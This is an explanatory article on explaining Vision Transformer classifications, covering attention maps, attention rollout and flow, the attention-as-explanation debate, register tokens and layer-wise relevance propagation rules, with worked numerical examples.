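# Relevance propagation through attention: explaining Vision Transformer classifications

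## What does a Vision Transformer compute, and what would explain its answer?

A Vision Transformer is a neural network that classifies an image by cutting it into square patches and passing information between them over many layers. Relevance propagation is a family of methods for explaining its answers. Given a trained network, an image and a class, such a method works backward from the network's score for that class and divides the score among the patches or individual pixels. A patch's share is its relevance. The shares form a heatmap over the image, which a person can inspect for problems, such as a dog classifier that relies on leashes.

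*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the Transformer, a machine translation network built around attention layers, without the recurrence and convolution of earlier designs. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) fed it image patches in place of words and changed as little else as possible. In the resulting Vision Transformer, a patch in one corner can draw on the opposite corner in the first layer, whereas a convolutional network combines neighbouring pixels first and distant ones only later. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that parts of their trained networks do combine distant patches this early. Because of this mixing, tracing a decision back to places in the picture takes some work.

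### From pixels to a class score

ViT-B/16 is the "Base" size of the model, with patches 16 pixels on a side. It is also a convenient test case for explanation methods. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) compared methods on eight networks, and the attention-based methods ran only on ViT-B/16. This was because the other transformers, some of which are hierarchical and merge patches into coarser grids, have no single attention matrix linking a class token to the whole image.

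The network divides a 224 × 224 pixel image into a 14 × 14 grid of 196 patches. Each patch holds 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 colour values, which a learned linear map turns into a token, a vector of 768 numbers. The network keeps this width from then on. (The number of colour values and the width are equal only by coincidence; ViT-Large maps the same 768 values to 1,024 numbers.) The network also adds a class token (CLS) at the front, making 197 tokens. Its starting vector is learned and is the same for every image.

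Attention by itself ignores the order of its inputs, so the network adds a position embedding to each token, which is a learned vector for the token's place in the sequence. In a quick ImageNet test with five labelled examples per class, Dosovitskiy and colleagues got about 64% accuracy with position embeddings and 61% without.

Twelve blocks follow, identical in form, each with its own weights. If z stands for all 197 tokens on entry, a block computes

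z′ = z + MSA(LN(z))

z″ = z′ + MLP(LN(z′))

where MSA is multi-head self-attention, MLP a small feed-forward network and LN layer normalisation. Both lines add an update to what was already there. The untouched term, "z +" or "z′ +", is the residual connection, and it carries a token's old content past the computation unchanged.

LayerNorm, which Ba, Kiros and Hinton (2016), in *Layer Normalization*, proposed to speed up training, rescales each token separately. With μ and σ the mean and standard deviation of the token's 768 entries,

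LN(x)ᵢ = γᵢ (xᵢ − μ) / √(σ² + ε) + βᵢ

where γ and β are learned and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Since σ depends on every entry of x, the step is not linear. Doubling a token's vector leaves the output practically unchanged.

Self-attention is the only step at which tokens exchange information. Three learned linear maps turn each normalised token into a query, a key and a value. The dot product of one token's query with another's key measures how well the two match. Stack the queries, keys and values as rows of matrices Q, K and V, let d be the length of a query, and the whole operation is

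A = softmax(QKᵀ/√d),  O = AV

Softmax exponentiates the entries of a row and divides them by their sum, so every row of A holds positive weights that add up to 1. Row i of O is an average of all the values, weighted by row i of A. Vaswani and colleagues divided the dot products by √d because they suspected that large products would push the softmax into a region where its output hardly changes with its input. The dot product of two vectors with d independent entries of mean 0 and variance 1 has variance d, so large products become more likely as d grows.

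Each block of ViT-B/16 runs twelve of these operations, called heads, in parallel, each with its own linear maps and d = 64. Another linear map combines their outputs into an update of 768 numbers per token. Across its twelve blocks, the model computes 144 attention matrices for one image, each 197 by 197.

Because O = AV is a sum over source tokens, the update to a token splits exactly into one vector per source token when A is held fixed. *Information Flow Routes* (2024) applies this decomposition to language models. But A depends on the same tokens through Q and K, so a patch can affect the output both through the value it supplies and through the weights it helps to set. Propagation methods differ considerably in how they treat these weights.

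The MLP processes each token separately. It expands the token's 768 numbers to 3,072, applies a nonlinear function called GELU to each, and maps the result back to 768. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) introduced this function in *Gaussian Error Linear Units (GELUs)* as GELU(x) = xΦ(x), where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is at most x. Large positive inputs pass almost unchanged, large negative inputs come out near zero, and moderately negative inputs give small negative outputs; GELU(−1) is about −0.16. The older ReLU, max(0, x), never gives a negative output. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020), in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, note that the classic form of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes relevance back one layer at a time by fixed rules, assumed ReLU.

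After the twelfth block, the network normalises the CLS vector once more, and a linear layer turns it into one class score, or logit, per class (1,000 for ImageNet). A final softmax over the classes converts the scores to probabilities. An explanation can start from either a score or a probability, but the score is the cleaner target because the probability of "dog" can rise when only the score for "cat" has dropped.

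The network discards the final states of the patch tokens, so in the twelfth block only the CLS row of each attention matrix affects the score. That row holds 197 of the matrix's 38,809 weights. Dosovitskiy and colleagues kept the CLS token mostly to stay close to the text model. Averaging the patch tokens worked about as well once they had retuned the learning rate, and in a network that does this, relevance would start from all the patches at once.

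### The attention graph

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, represented the exchange between tokens as a graph. Its nodes are the tokens at every layer, and its edges run from each token to the tokens of the layer below, weighted by attention. Extra weight on the edge from a token to its own earlier state represents the residual connection. To calculate how much of an input token reaches a later one, one multiplies the weights along each path between them and adds the results. *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (2022) works through an example with three tokens and two layers, in which the input of CLS reaches its own second-layer state by three paths.

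Averaging the heads in ViT-B/16 gives a graph with 13 levels of 197 nodes. There are 197¹¹ (roughly 10²⁵) paths from any one patch at the bottom to CLS at the top. Attention rollout, a method from the same paper, sums over all of them with a dozen matrix multiplications.

The graph leaves out most of the network, including the values, MLPs and normalisation. An edge of weight 0.5 means that half of the average came from that token, but it doesn't show whether the token's value raised or lowered the dog score. Chefer and colleagues call reducing a head to its attention scores "myopic", which seems fair.

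### What a map is supposed to show

"Saliency map" is the general term for a heatmap that gives each pixel or patch a number for its part in the output. The simplest method uses the gradient, the derivative of the class score with respect to each pixel, which measures how fast the score would change if that pixel changed slightly. Nishankar and colleagues reserve the name "Saliency" for the absolute value of this gradient. But a pixel's sensitivity differs from its share of the score. *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues, 2026) points out that gradients can saturate, so a score may depend heavily on a patch and still barely react to a small change in it.

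A map is class-specific if it changes with the class being explained. This seems a minimal requirement for explaining an answer such as "dog", but Chefer and colleagues observed that many computer vision methods return practically the same map for every class, even when the image contains several objects.

There are two competing standards for judging a heatmap, faithfulness and localisation. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's actual reasoning, and they separate it from plausibility, which is how convincing people find it. A heatmap is therefore faithful to the extent that it shows what the network uses. Localisation measures how well the heatmap matches the position of the labelled object, as given by a box or an outlined mask.

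A map can be faithful and still miss the object, because the network may not have used the object. If a classifier recognises dogs by their leashes, a faithful map highlights the leash and scores badly on localisation, but exposing such shortcuts is a large part of the map's purpose. The network may also use only part of the object. If it identifies a dog from the muzzle alone, a faithful map leaves the rest of the dog dark. Chefer and colleagues remark that the field has never agreed whether a map should cover the whole object or only the few places that decide the label. A map can also localise the object perfectly without explaining the classification, as it would if a program outlined the dog without consulting the classifier.

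Jacovi and Goldberg therefore advise against using human labels to judge faithfulness. An explanation should work for wrong predictions too, and labels record what the model should have done. They are equally wary of user studies. They imagine a text classifier whose heatmap marks random content words when the answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to tell right answers from wrong ones and perform better, even though the heatmap doesn't show how the classifier decides.

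Faithfulness can't be measured directly, because nobody can observe a network's "reasoning" and compare a map against it. Researchers rely on proxies, such as deleting the marked pixels and checking how the score changes. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis on text models, still describes validating faithfulness as an open problem. Jacovi and Goldberg don't expect any method to be faithful on every input, and would rather ask how faithful a method is, for which models and on which inputs.

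### Three tokens and two classes

A made-up last layer illustrates the difficulty. It has three tokens (CLS, patch 1 and patch 2), one attention head, and no MLP or normalisation. CLS attends to the three tokens with weights 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, respectively. Everything between the values and the class scores is then linear, so we can fold the classifier's readout into the values. This gives one number per token and class, which is the amount the token would add to that class's score if CLS gave it all its attention. CLS's residual connection adds 0.2 to both class scores.

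| | CLS | Patch 1 | Patch 2 | Residual | Class score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | | |
| Value for "dog" | 0.5 | −0.4 | 3 | | |
| Weight × value, "dog" | 0.1 | −0.2 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Value for "cat" | 0.5 | 2 | −1 | | |
| Weight × value, "cat" | 0.1 | 1.0 | −0.3 | 0.2 | 1.0 |

Both classes score 1.0, but on different evidence. Patch 2 raises the dog score and patch 1 lowers it; the reverse is true for the cat score. The attention weights are the same for both classes and largest on patch 1, so displaying them as the explanation of "dog" would highlight the patch that lowers the dog score.

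The products in the table divide the dog score exactly, adding up to 1.0, but they do not predict what happens if patch 2 is removed. Subtracting its 0.9 from the dog score leaves 0.1. In the model, the softmax would spread the lost attention over the remaining tokens, with weights of 0.2/0.7 and 0.5/0.7, and the score would fall to about 0.06. The gap is wider for "cat" without patch 1, where subtraction gives 0 and recomputation gives −0.2. The contributions are therefore not independent, even with only three tokens and one layer. Jacovi and Goldberg list this independence among the assumptions on which heatmaps rest, and add that they do not necessarily endorse it.

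So far, 0.3 of each score belongs to no patch, with 0.1 coming from the value of CLS and 0.2 from its residual connection. In a real network, CLS reaches the last block with information it gathered from the patches in the previous eleven blocks, so an explanation has to trace this 0.3 back through them. Some of it may end at the starting vector of CLS, which is the same for every image and corresponds to no place in the picture. The patch tokens have the same problem, because by the twelfth block "patch 2" is a mixture of many patches and its 0.9 can't be assigned to one square of the image.

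The question is how to divide a class score among 196 patches. Twelve blocks lie between the patches and the score, and each block has residual connections, normalisation, an MLP, and attention weights that depend on the patches.

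## What do attention maps and attention rollout show?

An attention map is the quickest heatmap to produce because it uses weights that the network has already computed. In the last block of ViT-B/16, each of the twelve heads has a CLS row of 197 attention weights. To draw the map, one averages the twelve rows, drops the weight from CLS to itself, arranges the other 196 in the 14 × 14 grid and enlarges the grid to the size of the image. This requires no backward pass or choice of class.

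### The last layer alone

*Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet, Oquab and colleagues, 2023) traces the popularity of attention maps to DINO, a 2021 method for training Vision Transformers without labels. In a DINO model, the last layer's attention often covers an object so neatly that the map resembles a segmentation. Such a map does not show the reason for a classification, because DINO training involves no classes and there is therefore no class score to explain.

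In a classifier, the attention map also doesn't depend on the predicted class. If you swapped the "dog" and "cat" rows of the final linear layer, the network would label dogs as cats, but its attention maps would stay the same.

The map also omits the values, and for a single head we can calculate exactly how much this matters. Suppose CLS gives a token weight a, the token's value is v, and the head's output for CLS is O. If we remove the token and the softmax spreads its weight over the others, the output changes by

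a(O − v) / (1 − a)

The effect of removing a token depends on its weight and on how far its value lies from the average, O. Removing a token with half of all the attention changes nothing if its value equals O. In the three-token example, the attention output for "dog" is 0.8, and patch 1 has weight 0.5 and value −0.4. Removing patch 1 raises the dog score by 1.2, from 1.0 to 2.2. Averaging the heads loses more information, because each head has its own values and the same weight can change the score a lot in one head and hardly at all in another.

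Earlier layers also mix information between tokens. Abnar and Zuidema studied this in a six-layer text Transformer trained to predict whether the next verb in a sentence should be singular or plural. Above the third layer, the attention weights were close to uniform, which they attributed to the tokens all carrying similar information by then. They also replaced each word in turn with an "unknown" marker and measured how much the probability of the correct answer changed. The rank correlation between these changes and the last layer's CLS attention averaged only 0.29, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

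### Attention rollout

Rollout corrects for the earlier mixing and leaves the other omissions as they are. It assumes that each layer mixes the tokens linearly, in the proportions given by the attention weights. The first step is to average the heads of each layer into one matrix A. The next is to account for the residual connection. If a block turned the tokens z into z + Az, this would equal (A + I)z, where I is the identity matrix, and halving the sum makes every row add up to 1 again:

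Â = 0.5A + 0.5I

Finally, one multiplies these matrices from the last layer down to the first and reads off the CLS row of the product.

For the three-token example we need a second attention layer below the first. Let CLS attend to CLS, patch 1 and patch 2 there with weights 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. Patch 1 attends with weights 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, and patch 2 with 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8. Averaging with the identity gives:

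| From | To CLS | To patch 1 | To patch 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer, CLS | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Earlier layer, CLS | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Earlier layer, patch 1 | 0.05 | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| Earlier layer, patch 2 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.90 |

CLS reaches each input by three paths, one through each token in the middle:

CLS: 0.60 × 0.70 + 0.25 × 0.05 + 0.15 × 0.05 = 0.44

Patch 1: 0.60 × 0.15 + 0.25 × 0.65 + 0.15 × 0.05 = 0.26

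Patch 2: 0.60 × 0.15 + 0.25 × 0.30 + 0.15 × 0.90 = 0.30

Last-layer attention ranked patch 1 first, at 0.5 against 0.3 for patch 2. Rollout ranks patch 2 first, at 0.30 against 0.26, because the token that CLS attended to most had drawn heavily on patch 2. This seems to be an improvement for "dog", whose score the patch 2 token raises, but rollout gives the same values for "cat", whose score that token lowers.

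Rollout uses the identity matrix to represent residual connections (also called skip connections), although *In Transformer We Trust?* (Mondal and Jagtap, 2026) incorrectly says that it ignores them. Its weakness is the assumption that every token keeps exactly half of itself in every layer, however large or small the update is. This matters even in the small example. Without the identity, the CLS row would be (0.16, 0.24, 0.60), and patch 2's lead would grow from slight to large.

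In the verb experiment, rollout raised the last-layer correlation with word removal from 0.29 to 0.71. The correlation with input gradients rose less, from 0.46 to 0.54. Abnar and Zuidema also tested DistilBERT, a pretrained language model, on a sentiment task. There, the correlation with gradients was 0.13 for rollout and 0.09 for raw attention, both close to zero.

One of their sentences also shows how rollout treats opposing evidence. The subject was "article", and the plural noun "systems" stood between it and the missing verb. The model correctly predicted a singular verb, but rollout gave high weight to both nouns, even though "systems" suggests a plural verb. Chefer and colleagues point out more generally that contributions which should cancel can add up to a high rollout score. Many images could cause this, such as a photograph of a dog and a cat.

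### Attention flow

Abnar and Zuidema proposed a second method, attention flow, which treats the entries of Â as the capacities of pipes. It computes the most that could flow from the final CLS state to a given patch if no pipe carried more than its capacity and nothing leaked where pipes meet. A single path can carry only as much as its narrowest pipe allows, whereas rollout multiplies the weights along the path. Many paths in a deep network share pipes, so the total flow isn't simply the sum of what each path could carry alone. Finding the largest total is the maximum-flow problem of graph theory.

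In the two-layer example, the three paths to a patch share no connections, so their flows can be added. Patch 1 gets 0.15 + 0.25 + 0.05 = 0.45, patch 2 gets 0.15 + 0.25 + 0.15 = 0.55, and CLS itself gets 0.70. These scores add up to 1.70 because attention flow computes each one separately, with the full capacity of the network available, rather than dividing a fixed total among them. Like rollout, attention flow does not distinguish between classes or separate positive from negative contributions.

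Attention flow also takes much more computation than rollout. With d layers and n tokens, Abnar and Zuidema give the computation as proportional to d·n² for rollout and to its square, d²·n⁴, for flow. For ViT-B/16 these come to about 470,000 and 220 billion. They are growth rates, not running times, but the difference explains why Chefer and colleagues left attention flow out of their experiments. In the verb experiment, flow agreed with gradients somewhat better than rollout did (0.61 against 0.54), but it agreed no better with word removal.

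### Is attention an explanation?

Before Vision Transformers existed, researchers working on text had already debated whether attention explains a model's predictions. Jain and Wallace (2019) argued in *Attention is not Explanation* that if it does, attention weights should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and different weights should lead to a different prediction. They tested both conditions mainly on BiLSTMs, recurrent networks that read a text in both directions, with a single attention layer to combine the words.

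Attention agreed only weakly with gradients. On the classification tasks, their average rank correlation ranged from 0.08 to 0.47, depending on the dataset and class. It rose to between 0.65 and 0.81 when the BiLSTM was replaced with an encoder that processes each word separately. This suggests that much of the disagreement arises because the BiLSTM mixes information between words, so the state at the position of "waste" also holds information about the words around it.

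Jain and Wallace also tested whether changing a trained model's attention weights changes its prediction. They first shuffled the weights, then searched for weights as different as possible from the originals that left the prediction nearly the same, and they often found them. In one negative film review, the original attention fell on "waste" and the altered attention on "was", but the model's output was 0.01 both times. They argued that the two words can't both be responsible for the prediction.

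In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) found the correlation results convincing but rejected the inference from altered weights. A trained model computes its attention with parameters that were trained together with the rest of the network. Inserting new weights by hand, separately for each text, does not show that any model would produce them. They added that attention may offer *an* explanation without being the only one. A two-class model reduces a review of perhaps 179 words to one number, which many different weightings will produce.

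They proposed four tests of their own:

- They froze attention at equal weights for all words. On two news datasets performance barely fell (from 0.964 to 0.960 on one of them, measured by F1, which combines precision and recall). They concluded that such datasets can't settle the question, since the model hardly needs attention there.
- They retrained the model from eight random starting points to see how much attention varies anyway. It was stable on film-review sentences and fairly arbitrary for patients without diabetes in a set of hospital records.
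- They gave a trained model's attention weights to a simpler network that sees each word without its context. On the diabetes task this network scored 0.753 with the borrowed weights, 0.699 with weights it learned itself and 0.404 with equal weights.
- They trained whole models to match the original predictions while attending elsewhere. Such models exist, but their attention differed less than the hand-altered weights had. As guides for the simpler network, their weights did much worse on three of four datasets and equally well on the fourth.

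*Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports on a later attempt to extend the last test, in which the training failed to produce different attention on question answering and inference tasks. Alternative weights seem easiest to find where the output is simplest.

The three-token example behaves the same way. If CLS attended to itself with weight 0.88, to patch 1 with 0 and to patch 2 with 0.12, the dog score would still be exactly 1.0, but the cat score would drop to 0.52. Only the original weights produce both original scores, because the two scores and the requirement that the weights sum to 1 give three equations in three unknowns.

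Different attention weights can also produce the same output in a Vision Transformer, which has many more classes than the text models but also many more weights. In one head of ViT-B/16, CLS assigns 197 weights that sum to 1, and the output is a vector of 64 numbers, so the weights can shift in at least 132 independent directions without changing the output. Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection also applies, since nothing guarantees that the network's queries and keys could produce the shifted weights. Attention probably agrees weakly with other importance measures in images too, because a patch token in the last block has already been mixed with other tokens in eleven blocks, which makes it more like the BiLSTM's words than the separately encoded ones. The reported correlations come from text models with one attention layer, so they are weak evidence of the size of the problem in images.

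### Bright spots in the background

The attention maps of many Vision Transformers have a defect in which a few isolated patches of sky or wall appear bright, often brighter than the object. Darcet and colleagues found that in DINOv2, the successor to DINO, the final token vectors for these patches had norms (lengths) about ten times as large as those of the others. In the largest DINOv2 model, 2.37% of tokens had such large norms. These tokens emerged around layer 15 of 40, and only after a third of the training.

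The high-norm tokens sat on patches that closely resembled their neighbours. Darcet and colleagues trained linear models to recover information from these tokens and from ordinary patch tokens. A patch's position was harder to recover from the high-norm tokens (23% accuracy against 42%), and so were its pixels, but the content of the whole image was much easier. On a dataset of aircraft types, a classifier given a single high-norm token reached 79% accuracy, against 17% with an ordinary one. They interpret this to mean that the network learns which patches are redundant, discards their contents and uses the tokens to store information about the whole image.

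If this is right, a bright spot on the wall correctly shows where CLS attends but is misleading about which part of the picture matters. The map places each token's weight at its original patch, but the token at the bright spot no longer represents its patch. Rollout does not solve the problem, because its identity matrix ties every token to its own position, which leaves much of the weight on the wall.

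To fix this, Darcet and colleagues added extra learned tokens, called registers, to the input and discarded them at the end. In the resulting models, the high-norm patch tokens disappeared and the registers took over their role. One register was enough to visibly clean the maps, but the team used four in most experiments, which increased computation by less than 2%.

*Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (Jiang, Dravid and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to do this without retraining. In a ViT-B/16 from OpenCLIP, a family of models trained on images with captions, the large norms appeared after the MLP of layer 6, and strong CLS attention to the same patches appeared directly afterwards. Fewer than ten neurons in that MLP seemed to drive the effect. Jiang and colleagues could move the bright spots around the image, or out of it into an added blank token, by copying the high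 activations of such neurons to a chosen position and setting them to zero elsewhere.

They also set the neurons to zero everywhere, which cut the model's ImageNet accuracy by about 20%, so the network does need the high-norm tokens. When they moved the large norms onto misleading words written across objects, the writing fooled the model in 7.5% of images, down from 50.5%. That is about as low as when they blanked out the words in the image, which supports the view that a high-norm token loses the content of its patch.

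Registers make attention maps cleaner partly because the maps don't display the attention that registers receive. Much of the attention that used to go to the wall now goes to a register. A cleaner map also doesn't always match the object better. Jiang and colleagues turned last-layer maps into object outlines and measured their overlap with hand-drawn ones. DINOv2 scored 38.3 without registers, 33.9 with trained registers and 38.9 with an added blank token, yet the model with trained registers labelled the most pixels correctly (91.4%, against 87.6% for the other two). That model came from a separate training run, so the registers may not account for the whole difference.

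In *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026) repeated the original study on more models and confirmed that registers clean the maps of DINOv2. In sample images from the Large version of DINOv2, however, they found bright spots in the attention map where the tokens' norms were unremarkable. Darcet and colleagues had treated bright spots and large norms as the same problem, but looking for large norms won't find every misleading spot.

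Baxevanakis and colleagues also found high-norm tokens in models with fewer than 300 million parameters. This is less of a correction than they suggest, because Darcet and colleagues had already reported such tokens in the Base versions of OpenCLIP and DeiT-III, a classifier trained with labels. The pattern changes in hierarchical models. In one Pyramid Vision Transformer, high-norm tokens were worse than ordinary ones for classifying the image (64% against 69%). Baxevanakis and colleagues still regard the cause of high-norm tokens as unknown.

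### What attention maps are good for

A low weight is more informative than a high one. According to the formula for removing a token, a token with a weight near zero has little effect on the head's output unless its value is very far from the average. A dark patch in one head's map is therefore reasonable evidence that CLS received little information directly from that token in that head. Information from the token could still have reached CLS through another head, an earlier layer or a different token.

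Attention maps are also useful for finding objects, a task that doesn't require them to explain a class. LOST, which locates objects without labelled examples, uses the features from which a Vision Transformer computes its attention. Darcet and colleagues found that training DINOv2 with registers raised LOST's rate of correct localisations on a standard set of photographs from 35.3% to 55.4%. With OpenCLIP, the rate fell slightly, from 38.8% to 37.1%, but there they had used the values, in which the background spots were hardly visible even without registers. A token can evidently attract attention through its key but pass on little of what makes it unusual, which is another reason to look at the values before trusting a bright spot.

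People still use attention widely for debugging despite the dispute, as Mondal and Jagtap note. They describe a tool that displays attention by head, layer, and individual query and key entries, so that users can look for heads with a recognisable function. Attention can also reveal mistakes. Jiang and colleagues asked a visual question-answering model about the man closest to the camera, and once they had cleared the background spots, they saw that its attention was on the wrong man. An engineer could follow up this lead by covering the man the model attended to and checking whether the answer changes.

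## How does layer-wise relevance propagation work, and where does a transformer break it?

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the score of a chosen class, so it can give "dog" and "cat" different maps, whereas attention weights are the same for every class. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) introduced LRP two years before the Transformer appeared. The paper defined it by a constraint called conservation, which requires relevance to add up to the same total in every layer, from the class score down to the pixels.

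Conservation alone does little to constrain a relevance map. Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2015), in *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition*, point out that it would be satisfied by a map that gave every pixel an equal share of the score, or by one that gave the whole score to the first pixel. An LRP map is informative because of the rule used to divide relevance at each step.

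### Dividing relevance in a linear layer

A neuron j receives activations aᵢ through weights wᵢⱼ. Write cᵢⱼ for the contribution of input i and sⱼ for the sum, including the bias bⱼ:

cᵢⱼ = aᵢwᵢⱼ,  sⱼ = Σᵢ cᵢⱼ + bⱼ

The neuron then applies an activation function such as ReLU to sⱼ. Suppose the backward pass has already given the neuron a relevance Rⱼ. Each input gets a share of Rⱼ in proportion to its contribution, and adds up the shares from all the neurons it feeds:

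Rᵢ = Σⱼ (cᵢⱼ / sⱼ) Rⱼ

Without a bias, the fractions cᵢⱼ / sⱼ of each neuron sum to 1, so the total relevance of the inputs equals that of the neurons. Repeating the step layer by layer preserves the class score down to the pixels. A bias also receives a share of the relevance, which corresponds to no location in the image. If the inputs contribute 3 and −1 and the bias adds 2, the bias receives half. One can spread this share over the inputs or treat the bias as an extra input whose activation is always 1.

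The activation function doesn't appear in the formula. Bach and colleagues assumed a function that never decreases and returns 0 for an input of 0, as ReLU does. For such functions, they considered each input's contribution to the sum a sensible measure of its part in the output.

In the three-token example, with the attention weights held fixed, this rule simply returns the products of attention weight and value.

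### The epsilon, z-plus and gamma rules

The basic rule fails when contributions nearly cancel, because it then divides by a number close to zero. The epsilon rule adds a small constant to the denominator, with the same sign as the sum:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ cᵢⱼ / (sⱼ + ε·sign(sⱼ)) · Rⱼ

If a neuron has contributions 3 and −1, no bias and relevance 2, a negligible ε gives its inputs relevances of 3 and −1. With ε = 0.5, they get 2.4 and −0.8, which sum to 1.6, and ε absorbs the other 0.4. A larger ε makes the relevance map more stable but loses more relevance.

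The z-plus rule counts only positive contributions. Writing c⁺ for max(0, c), it is

Rᵢ = Σⱼ cᵢⱼ⁺ / (Σₖ cₖⱼ⁺) · Rⱼ

and it gives 2 and 0 in the example. No share can exceed the relevance being divided, so nothing explodes, but the map no longer shows that the second input opposed the result. Montavon and colleagues say openly that requiring a positive map amounts to assuming that the model has no contradictory evidence. For a photograph of a dog and a cat, that assumption is hard to defend.

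The gamma rule is a compromise. It keeps all contributions and gives the positive ones extra influence:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (cᵢⱼ + γcᵢⱼ⁺) / (sⱼ + γΣₖ cₖⱼ⁺) · Rⱼ

This form applies when the sum is positive, and γ here is unrelated to the learned scale in LayerNorm. With γ = 0.25, the first input gets 3.75/2.75 × 2, or about 2.73, and the second gets −1/2.75 × 2, or about −0.73. At γ = 0 the rule becomes the epsilon rule, and as γ grows it approaches z-plus. The rule is meant to reduce noise, which builds up in deep networks because gradients can change erratically between similar inputs. Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues (2024) found in *AttnLRP* that this noise is marked in Vision Transformers and hardly visible in language models.

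Bach and colleagues separated positive from negative contributions in another way, dividing a fraction α of the relevance among the positive contributions and a fraction β among the negative ones, with α + β = 1. Setting α = 1 and β = 0 gives z-plus. They illustrated the rule with α = β = ½, which would give both inputs in the example a relevance of 1, even though one raised the sum and the other lowered it. With α = 2 and β = −1, the inputs get 4 and −2, so the signs at least match those of the contributions.

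### Deep Taylor decomposition

These rules began largely as heuristics. Montavon and colleagues tried to justify them with the Taylor expansion, which approximates a function near a reference point by a straight line. If the reference is a root, meaning an input for which the class score is zero, the expansion divides the score among the pixels according to how far each pixel is from its value in the reference and how steeply the score depends on that pixel at the reference.

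Finding a good root for a whole network is slow and may fail. Bach and colleagues add that a search near the original image can return a root that looks identical to it, which makes the explanation useless. Deep Taylor decomposition therefore expands one neuron at a time. It treats the neuron's relevance as its activation multiplied by a factor from the layers above, and assumes this factor stays constant when the neuron's inputs change slightly. A neuron with ReLU and no positive bias always has a root, since it outputs zero when all its inputs are zero.

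The choice of root determines the rule. Suppose both inputs in the example equal 1 and their weights are 3 and −1, so the output is 2. Lowering the first input to one third and leaving the second unchanged brings the output to zero, because the first input's contribution of 1 cancels the second's −1. The entire drop of 2 comes from the first input, which gives the z-plus rule. Shrinking both inputs to zero gives the epsilon rule. Choosing the nearest root in ordinary distance gives the w² rule, named for dividing relevance in proportion to the squared weights.

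| Rule | Inputs at the root | Relevance of input 1 | Relevance of input 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epsilon (ε near 0) | 0, 0 | 3 | −1 |
| Gamma, γ = 0.25 | 0.09, 0.27 | 2.73 | −0.73 |
| Z-plus | 0.33, 1 | 2 | 0 |
| w² | 0.4, 1.2 | 1.8 | 0.2 |

Every row conserves the relevance of 2, but each explains the neuron relative to a different comparison point. Under w², the second input gets positive relevance because the shortest way to turn the neuron off includes raising that input. Deep Taylor decomposition thus replaces the choice of a rule with the choice of a comparison point, which is easier to reason about, though the theory does not single out one correct point. Montavon and colleagues chose the point mainly by the range of permitted inputs. Activations after a ReLU can't be negative, which suggests z-plus, and for pixels they derived a rule that uses the lowest and highest permitted values.

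They tested the idea on pairs of handwritten digits, where the network had to detect a digit from 0 to 3 next to a distracting digit from 4 to 9. Expanding the whole network around a nearby input where the score was almost zero lost a large fraction of the relevance, while the neuron-by-neuron rules preserved it. They also produced maps for two large convolutional networks for photographs and judged them by eye. The maps looked reasonable, highlighting features such as a shark's fin and a motorbike's wheels. They skipped these networks' normalisation layers in the backward pass, an early sign of a difficulty that is much worse in transformers.

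### When LRP equals gradient times input

Gradient times input is a simpler method that multiplies each input by the derivative of the class score f with respect to it. In a ReLU network, the epsilon rule with ε = 0 gives exactly the same map. To see why, suppose that every neuron in one layer has relevance Rⱼ = aⱼ · ∂f/∂aⱼ. This is true at the output, where the relevance is the score itself. An active ReLU neuron has aⱼ = sⱼ, so the sums cancel:

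Rᵢ = Σⱼ (aᵢwᵢⱼ / sⱼ) · sⱼ · ∂f/∂aⱼ = aᵢ Σⱼ wᵢⱼ · ∂f/∂aⱼ = aᵢ · ∂f/∂aᵢ

The last step uses the chain rule. An inactive neuron has zero activation, so it adds nothing to either side of the relation. The relation therefore holds in the layer below, and repeating the argument extends it to every earlier layer. It still holds with biases, but the map then no longer adds up to the score.

*HiLRP* (Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues, 2026) uses the equality to adapt LRP to hierarchical Vision Transformers. It changes how certain layers behave in the backward pass, then computes gradient times input. Any step it doesn't change follows the ordinary gradient. The equality also means that using the epsilon rule throughout a ReLU network adds nothing to gradient times input. LRP differs from that method only where one chooses another rule or the network contains other operations.

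Euler's theorem on homogeneous functions explains how those other operations affect the total. If multiplying all inputs of a function by t multiplies its output by tᵏ, then gradient times input, summed over the inputs, equals k times the output. A ReLU network without biases has k = 1, so conservation holds. But k is 2 for the product of two matrices that both vary with the input, and almost exactly 0 for LayerNorm.

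### Residual sums

Bach and colleagues specified that their rules apply directly only to a neuron that applies a function to each input, sums the results, and then transforms the sum. Residual connections fit this description but can still produce large relevances of opposite sign. Suppose that one entry of a token is 100, the block's update to it is −99, and the result, 1, has relevance 1. Each part's share of the relevance is its value divided by the result, so the old content gets 100 and the update gets −99, which still add up to 1.

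These numbers are correct, since the two terms really did add 100 and −99, but their total stays at 1 only if the cancellation survives the rest of the backward pass. If a bias further down absorbs 1% of the 100, the total falls from 1 to 0. A stabiliser helps little. With ε = 1, the shares are still 50 and −49.5, and half of the original relevance is lost. ViT-B/16 has two residual sums in each of its twelve blocks, so such pairs can form and grow in many places.

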